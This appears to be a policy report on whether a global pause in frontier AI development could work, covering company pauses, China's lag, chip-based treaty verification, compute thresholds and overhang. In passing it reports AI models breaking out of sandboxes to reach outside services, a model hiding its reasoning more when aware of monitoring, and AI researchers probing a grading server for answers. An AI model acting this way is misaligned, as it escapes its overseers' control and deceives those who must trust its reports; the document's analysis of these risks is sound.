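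Two more assumptions favour a pause. The model treats a pause as removing the danger completely, but if some danger remained, states would have less reason to keep to it. The model also leaves out the problem of detecting cheats. Roussel and colleagues accept that a pause could be in every state's interest and still fail because nobody could verify it. They show that the racing argument does not apply in every situation. They don't show that today's governments are in a situation where a pause would hold, and they concede that competition still dominates.

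### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has given the argument a small real test. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It paused partly because of the break-in and partly because of preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "Critical" under OpenAI's own rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

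The September pause was broader but did not last longer. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to search only an offline copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI permanently stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired system, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

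Rivals did carry on. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might now release models on different schedules as both prepared to go public.

But OpenAI stopped alone and was not ruined. It complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but still released GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing internal training and holding back models as part of how the company now works. Some competitive pressure also favoured a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

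These were partial pauses of about two weeks each. They disprove the literal claim that no company can stop by itself for any length of time. But they are very weak evidence about a six-month pause, and no evidence about a halt lasting decades, because a company can make up for two lost weeks more easily than for a lost year. Each time, OpenAI also had a specific fault to fix and a fairly clear test of whether it had fixed it, which a company waiting for a solution to alignment would not have.

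### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic once promised to pause under certain conditions, regardless of what anyone else did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

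Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause unilaterally because of a "collective action problem". According to the policy, if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

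Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, it will wait until it can or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every serious competitor can make such an argument and it can't. If even one rival in a close race is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, though it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

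In the model's terms, Anthropic has gone from a policy of pausing whatever its rivals do to one of pausing only if they are equally careful or far behind. That is how a player in a trust dilemma behaves. This change is good evidence that the racing argument persuades people who run a frontier company, but weaker evidence that the argument is right, since by the policy's own account the feared situation "has not yet arisen".

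Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than racing. Its tests, it explained, often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a company that wanted to keep its promise would therefore have had trouble knowing when the promise applied. Anthropic also said that a company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Government, meanwhile, had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness.

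The early history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers some evidence against the racing argument. Within months of its first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Rivals sometimes copy restraint instead of exploiting it, at least while it requires little sacrifice. However, Anthropic expects the safeguards for more capable models to cost much more than those it has built so far.

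### How far behind is China?

If the United States stopped alone, China's lag would determine how long the pause could last. Recent estimates of that lag are close to the six months that Scher and colleagues gave. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most of China's best. The research group Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to Tom's Hardware, the lag could grow to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

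The gap between American and Chinese models can look very large or very small, depending on the benchmark. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese model scores 47 and the best American one 65. On LiveBench, another set of tests, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, and Bloomberg Intelligence concluded that China was 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A difference of a few points may take weeks or a year to close, depending on the test, so Epoch AI's estimate in months is more useful for judging a pause. All these comparisons leave out the models that American companies have not released.

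On these numbers the American lead would cover a pause of perhaps half a year, less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The lead may cover a longer pause, though, because part of China's progress comes from America. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. China has its own chips, researchers and data, but it also gains from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one). If American companies paused, Chinese companies could catch up to the last American model by copying, but they would have to get past it by themselves. Nobody has measured how much that would slow them.

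Even a much longer lead might not make American officials comfortable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed for the past year, yet commentators keep saying China is catching up, often citing things that Qian thinks matter little at the frontier. If no lead is ever big enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to slow down. A country can use its lead to improve safety only if it decides beforehand how much of that lead it is willing to give up.

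### What the public wants

The model's outcome depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be, and Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see it as worse, partly because of polling. A 2023 YouGov poll found 43% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute was asking for. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that year found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. Roussel and colleagues also cite the Institute's 2025 poll, in which 64% thought superintelligence should not be built yet.

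These polls are decent evidence that most Americans would accept some kind of halt, but poor evidence of a trend, because each asked a different question. Roussel and colleagues treat the Reuters/Ipsos result as support for the Institute's 64%, but people can think AI is risky without wanting to prohibit superintelligence. They also cite Biden's order on safety testing, the Bletchley declaration and the new government safety institutes as signs that concern was turning into policy, but these all date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.

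The polls also cover only Americans, although the model suggests that the laggard's fears matter more. The pollsters did not ask whether the United States should stop if China did not.

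## Could a worldwide pause be checked and enforced?

If countries race partly because they can't tell whether their rivals have stopped, a worldwide pause needs a way to check. Ideas and computer code are easy to hide, so most proposals for a pause track chips and limit how much calculation anyone may do with them. Chips are harder to hide because only a few companies can make the best ones and a frontier model needs thousands of them.

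### Why chips?

Frontier AI runs on specialised chips. An H100, a common one from the American company Nvidia, cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre. Such chips do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer's processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rules on these chips would barely affect people who use computers for other things.

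The supply chain for advanced AI chips also depends on a few companies, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole chain. The main exception is China, which is developing its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips.

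Large data centres are also easy to notice. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city.

### What the MIRI treaty would require

Scher and colleagues turned these facts into a complete treaty text in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. Under the council, a technical body would maintain the detailed rules, coordinate inspections and collect records. The rules for training depend on its size:

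| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New models, above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and the limits above | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

The second rule exists because 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. The developers of many of these models had published the weights, so nobody could take them back, but governments could still stop people from making large improvements to the models. The technical body could also grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

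Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Governments would move the smaller clusters into larger data centres, and the owners would use them remotely. Each government would keep a register of its clusters, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before any chips moved. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop making them.

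Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell, the chips would have to stay off. Chips that could reliably report their own activity would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think the best versions are two to five years away.

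The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10^22 operations, but two years to do 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models but would struggle to train a banned one.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they sketch a hypothetical path with six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would tell each other confidentially where their data centres are and announce large training runs in advance. They would then test ways of checking chips while negotiating the limits, which would take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth stage is for solving alignment and related problems, and the sixth is for building superintelligence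 safely.

Arms control has often moved in steps like these, and the early ones would require little sacrifice. But every delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, and its limits were set for the algorithms of 2025.

### A fixed limit gets weaker every year

The hardest technical objection to limiting compute is that developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

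C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

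At that rate, two years of algorithmic progress would cut the computation needed to train a given model by a factor of 36. A developer who obeyed the 10^24 limit could then train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations with today's algorithms. The limit on unregistered clusters would weaken at the same rate, so 16 H100s could train in 20 days a model that now takes them two years. After a little more than two and a half years, training runs that need no approval could produce models as capable as the ones the treaty was meant to ban.

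The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement, depending on which of Meta's model families they used, and they distrust the family that gave the highest figures. Scher and colleagues rely on an older estimate of a threefold improvement. The table shows what each rate would do to the treaty's limits in two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 operations would achieve, in today's operations | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 |
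|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 20 days |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^27 | 7 hours |

Even the factor of three would undermine the treaty within a few years. But these rates come from an industry with enormous budgets and complete freedom to experiment, and progress would presumably be slower under a treaty that restricted both.

One response is to keep lowering the limits. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, the treaty would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 operations to less than 3 × 10^22 within two years, and the largest cluster allowed without registration from 16 chips to less than one. Inspectors would soon have to check powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

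They would rather slow the algorithms down, so they propose banning research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips or ways of making them. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about entirely different kinds of AI that might need few chips. Members would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or even teaching prohibited work, while research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

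Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, but the fairly small number of people involved helps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only a few hundred may be critical. Far more people attend the top AI conferences (about 70,000) or work for the main chip companies (about a million). Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

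*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher says some aren't ready to use and others may turn out to be undesirable. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he also said it can be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. If a few people were developing a new idea on ordinary computers, an inspector would find very little.

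Enforcing a pause would intrude mainly on thousands of scientists and engineers if governments restrict research, and eventually on anyone with a good computer if they only lower the limits on computing power. American law offers a precedent for restricting research. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Whether that violates the right to free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*, which might have decided the question. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, because many private citizens work on machine learning and very few worked on hydrogen bombs.

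The treaty also assumes that existing models can't speed up AI research very much. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that they weren't obviously capable of it, so the treaty focused on training and let people keep using those models. Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors suggests that this judgment is out of date. If models that people may legally run can do the prohibited research, tracking the researchers is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to know what people were asking the models to do, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

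### Finding the chips that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They think governments can already track new chips, because so few factories make them, and can prevent the misuse of chips in monitored buildings, by cutting the power if necessary. They are much less confident that anyone can find existing chips whose owners have not declared them.

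Their estimate of what satellites can do comes from one analysis of public images. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. That is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but small sites are also physically harder to identify. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

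A site too small for satellites to recognise can still be large enough to matter. This table combines their findings with the calculations and timetable that Scher and colleagues attached to the treaty.

| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Can satellites find it? | When the timetable expects it on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About a day | Usually, unless someone hides it | Day 1 |
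| 1,000 | 12 days | Unreliably | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably not | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably not | Year 2 |

The timetable contradicts the treaty, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. The two-year estimate seems more believable for the smallest clusters.

Below 10,000 chips, then, governments would depend mainly on paperwork and people. Sales records are a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and smaller or unknown owners hold the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace many of those too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough and very high upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Ownership records also don't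 show where a chip is, and Epoch's public catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A cheat could also spread training over many small sites, which weakens the treaty's limit on clusters. Rahman (2026) reported this finding in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and recommended registries of individual chips, limits on memory and rewards for whistleblowers. The treaty does count memory as well as speed when it defines a cluster, but it asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips.

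The prospects for checking a pause are better inside declared buildings, and researchers are working on ways to check them even if neither government trusts the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to gather evidence of what a cluster is computing from the data that goes in and out of it. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

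The treaty would be harder to enforce against a determined government than a determined company, for two reasons. First, it allows lighter inspections at sensitive places such as military data centres, where a government would be most likely to put a secret project. Second, its strongest tool, the surprise inspection, can be blocked. Any member can request one at a suspicious site, which the host must open within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council would start with only China and the United States as members, so each could block inspections on its own territory. A refusal would look very suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites.

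### How much warning would there be?

No inspection system will catch everything, so it matters how long a cheat would need to gain a decisive advantage and whether others would notice and respond in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

In his example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped alone. The follower gets about 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. This supports the argument that a follower slows down once it has nobody to copy.

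Suppose both countries pause AI development but keep installing chips, so that their total compute doubles every six months. Neither gets further ahead, but a country that cheated could advance faster with each month of the pause. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The less warning time there is, the more monitoring each side needs, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. In Gan's example, this happens in the nineteenth month, when the warning time falls below 6.9 months.

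| Assumption | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

These figures are only illustrative, because Gan assumes what each country gains and loses instead of measuring it. They still give reason to doubt that a long pause would last. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a verified five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, but the pause lasts less than three years in every version above.

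The result depends heavily on the assumption that countries keep adding chips. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that nobody could stockpile enough for a quick breakout. A strict limit would greatly slow the decline in warning time that Gan describes, but it wouldn't stop it, because secret improvements in algorithms would also shorten the warning time.

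### Stopping the chips themselves

Some people would skip most of the monitoring and stop making the chips. David Krueger thinks this is the most robust way to end the race, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Krueger is a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and now runs the campaign group Evitable. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence published on openparliament.ca, that governments could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He granted that there might be cheaper ways, but thought this one well worth the cost if necessary.

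The main advantage of closing chip factories is that it is much easier to see whether a factory is open than to work out what a million chips are computing. Closing them would also give far more warning of cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, a country that wanted to start again might need a decade or more.

But Krueger's idea covers two different policies. If governments only stopped chip production, the roughly 20 million existing chips would last a few more years while algorithms kept improving. If governments also destroyed those chips, people would lose most of the AI they already use, which goes well beyond a pause. Governments would still have to search for hidden chips, and each one would be worth more. Scher and colleagues considered a production ban but decided against it because they think governments can track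 chips well enough to keep the benefits of using them. They see a ban as the fallback if tracking fails.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a more limited bill which, as its opponents at Free Beacon describe it, would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The domestic part wouldn't need a treaty and would be easy to enforce, since nobody can build a large data centre in secret. But companies could still train better models in the data centres they already have. The effect on other countries would depend on which exports the bill covered. A ban that included chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan could slow AI development in most of the world, but if it covered only chips shipped from the United States, data centres would go up elsewhere. The bill wouldn't create a worldwide pause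 by itself, though it might be a useful part of one.

### Is the nuclear treaty a good precedent?

Critics of a pause note that four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Free Beacon adds that American power did much more than the treaty to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries. Most American allies did without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, while Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain. South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering whether to do without them because they too are uncertain of American support.

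Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty point out that most of its 191 members never built a bomb. Four countries besides the original five now have nuclear weapons, but they are poor examples of the treaty failing to bind its members, because India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. This is good evidence that countries that join and stay in rarely end up with nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that the treaty is the reason, because the countries that most wanted a bomb had the most reason to stay out.

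Even if both sides are right about nuclear weapons, the record doesn't settle the question for AI. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, a treaty that four countries got around is far from adequate. But someone who wants a pause mainly to gain time would compare a treaty with an unrestricted race, and would welcome one that held back all but a few countries for decades.

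The technical comparison with nuclear monitoring is mixed. International inspectors already watch more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so permanent large-scale monitoring is clearly possible. AI chips also come from a narrower supply chain than most dangerous technologies. But unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls sixfold every year.

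A worldwide pause would also require the leaders in AI to stop, whereas the nuclear treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons. A closer precedent is the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of their intermediate-range missiles. Each side let the other inspect its former missile factories for thirteen years. The agreement still collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Inspections can show a government what its rival is doing at declared sites, but someone still has to decide how to respond to a violation.

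Scher and colleagues propose that members put increasing pressure on countries that refuse to join. Members would deny them AI chips and the machines that make them, then use sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. They could do this before the Executive Council had reviewed the evidence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

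These measures are credible against a country that has no advanced chip industry and no nuclear weapons. They might be enough if the United States and China both took part, because most other countries that might defy the pause would depend on chips that the members control. They are much less credible against China or the United States, because neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. If either stayed out or withdrew, the treaty's members would have no realistic way to stop it.

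## Would a pause make AI safer or more dangerous?

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously would oppose a pause even if governments or companies could make it hold for a few years, because they expect it would leave the world less safe. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 online debate, made the best-known version of that case. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Joe Carlsmith, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of a pause's benefits and dangers. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he is friendlier to a pause than Amodei is.

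He starts from the argument that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and that if the next generation arrives before researchers finish that work, people could lose control of it and die. He thinks anyone who accepts that this could happen but rules out slowing down is in effect planning to die in those cases. An opponent can answer that a pause wouldn't give researchers useful time or that it would add dangers of its own, and Belrose argued both.

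### Testing on the newest models

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argued that safety comes from trial and error. Nobody gets a complicated system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, change something and see whether the change worked. The pause then under discussion would have stopped development at about the level of GPT-4. She thought developers could already align models at that level fairly well, so researchers would have had little left to learn from them.

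Her evidence came from the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced mostly theory. Belrose thinks much of that theory was wrong and misled people for years. Progress came with large language models. Developers learned, for example, to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers people preferred, which turned erratic text generators into usable assistants. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan disputed this history, replying that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had got some things right before such models existed and had even described something like the direction alignment research later took.

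Comparing the years before 2020 with later years can show the difference between having no suitable model and having one, but not whether researchers who already have a capable model also need the next one. Work from 2026 addresses that question more directly.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Claude models did alignment research themselves, from coming up with hypotheses to running experiments and analysing the results. The experiments used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a secondhand summary, the Claude models did better than human researchers. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, in the system it uses to train its own products, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method may have fitted quirks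 of Qwen that Claude doesn't share.

Another Anthropic study had better results. It used AI systems as researchers to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced human researchers.

In a 2026 study, Tice and colleagues found that training a model on invented documents about misbehaving AI makes it misbehave more, and that documents about well-behaved AI might make it misbehave less. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues hadn't checked whether this works in frontier models, whether it survives the later stages of training, or how it affects models doing realistic tasks on their own.

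So only some methods developed on weaker models work on stronger ones, and nobody can tell which without trying them there. This supports a modest version of Belrose's claim. Newer models also fail in ways that older ones could not. If the world had stopped at GPT-4, researchers would not have seen the Hugging Face break-in or GPT-6 Astra's ability to hide its reasoning.

But her argument is much weaker against a pause that starts now. People would keep using existing models, so researchers could spend years studying those failures, many of which are far from solved. The argument also has no natural stopping point, because researchers could always learn something new from the next model, even one too dangerous to test. Belrose answers that AI should advance in small steps, so that people can use each well-tested generation to help align the next.

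Safety researchers may now need the newest models more to do research than to be studied. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow for the harder versions of the problem. In an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he worries that AI will speed up the work of making AI more capable while the work of making it safe still waits for people. AI could do very little alignment research in 2023, and a pause then would have kept it at that level. Today's models can do some, and could continue during a pause if the rules left them enough computing power. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* predicts that computing power will then become scarcer than researchers, and that AIs doing research may therefore experiment on models further behind the frontier than people do now, and extrapolate.

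But these AI researchers are not yet trustworthy. In the April experiment, one guessed the most common answers to maths questions, and another probed the server that marked its work to find the correct answers. They also did much better where success was easy to measure. Their best method recovered 94% of the possible improvement in checking mathematics, but only 47% in reviewing code.

In the second, more optimistic half of her essay, Belrose expected training to remove any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not help the model earn good ratings. She also pointed out that researchers can read and change every weight in a model, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Others replied that a model could learn to behave well only towards the people who have power over it. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour supports this reply, since in some tests it hid the most when it had information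 about the monitoring. That doesn't reveal a plan to hurt anyone, but models are getting better at concealment, which would not happen if training reliably removed it.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stockpile of unused computing power or ideas that builds up during a pause. When the pause ends, developers could use the whole stockpile at once, and capabilities would jump. Researchers would then have no intermediate models to study, and the last well-tested generation might be too weak to help check the new one. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe came from jumps like this.

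She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. Developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. Matthew Barnett also argued, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, that a longer pause would lead to a larger jump. Others expect faster growth. In a comment on *Against argument from overhang risk*, one reader imagined Nvidia releasing three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much. But Nvidia usually takes about two years per generation, which would cut the figure to about 8.

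In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a pause would lead to a jump in AI capabilities only if two conditions were met. The limit would have to end suddenly or developers would have to find a way round it, and they would have to be able to catch up with where they would have been, instead of carrying on from where they stopped. If developers could catch up fully, AI would be as advanced after a two-year pause that ended suddenly as it would have been without one, and researchers would face two years of progress all at once. If they could not catch up at all, progress would continue at its usual pace, two years late. He expects something in between but does not know where. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and each new model brings in money, staff and better research tools that help to build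 the next.

Historical evidence is against a jump after a pause. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, an outside interruption, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 because of the Second World War and because private buyers couldn't get jet engines for years afterwards. Then somebody put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

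Heninger suggests three reasons jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban suddenly and completely. Investors and talented people leave a restricted industry, and the people are slow to return. If the industry was a big customer for some input, as AI is for chips, that input also improves more slowly.

His third reason is weaker if people keep using existing AI during the pause. Demand for chips might stay high, and companies could keep building data centres to run the models they already have. Ideas could also pile up without new chips. A machine-learning engineer commented in 2026 on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, that developers already have more ideas than they have the computing power to try. In a pause they would work through the backlog.

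The overhang argument therefore gives a good reason to end a pause gradually and to limit how many chips companies stockpile in the meantime, as Scher and colleagues propose, but not to reject every pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people often don't say whether they mean an overhang would make a pause harmful or only less helpful. It is easy to believe that a pause would be less helpful. For it to be harmful, a sudden jump at the end would have to reduce safety by more than the whole pause had improved it. Belrose thinks this is likely, because she doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out.

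### Careful developers stop, careless ones don't

A voluntary pause would hold back only the developers who chose to join, and the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to join. Belrose also expected the least cautious researchers to move to companies in countries that had not paused, perhaps working remotely.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company or country can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", slowing down by no more than its lead over its rivals. Or it can drop out of the race, in which case someone else leads, but it can still put most of its effort into safety research and publish the results. Which of these a pause becomes depends on how long it lasts and how close the rivals are.

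The harm from a less careful developer taking the lead depends on how much less careful it is. The summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest that the leading American companies differ little in how careful they are. If the companies with the most elaborate safety policies can let this happen, the world loses less when one of them falls behind. The difference in care might be larger between any of them and a company that does no safety testing.

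A law that binds every company in a country removes the problem within that country, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such laws. Before taking a potentially dangerous step, a company would have to persuade a neutral regulator that the step was safe, as aircraft makers do. Companies wouldn't have to merge or share their secrets. No such regulator has authority over countries that distrust each other, so the objection still mostly holds internationally.

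### Secret and military projects

Even a pause that every major country signed could lead to AI development continuing in secret. Carlsmith compares such a pause with the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no effective inspections. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for many years.

A secret AI project would have far fewer chips than the leading companies have now, but better algorithms would make up for that over time. If it has a share s of the leader's computing power, and algorithms get g times more efficient each year, it catches up with a paused leader after

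t = log(1/s) / log(g)

years. Carlsmith uses an older estimate, in which the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, so g is about 2.8. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated later shortens the times considerably.

| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Years to catch up, halving every 8 months | Years to catch up, sixfold gain each year |
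|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Both columns assume that the secret researchers improve their algorithms as fast as the whole open industry did. That is unlikely because they would have few people and few chips for experiments, though AI that does research could speed them up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He doubts that a pause could last for decades.

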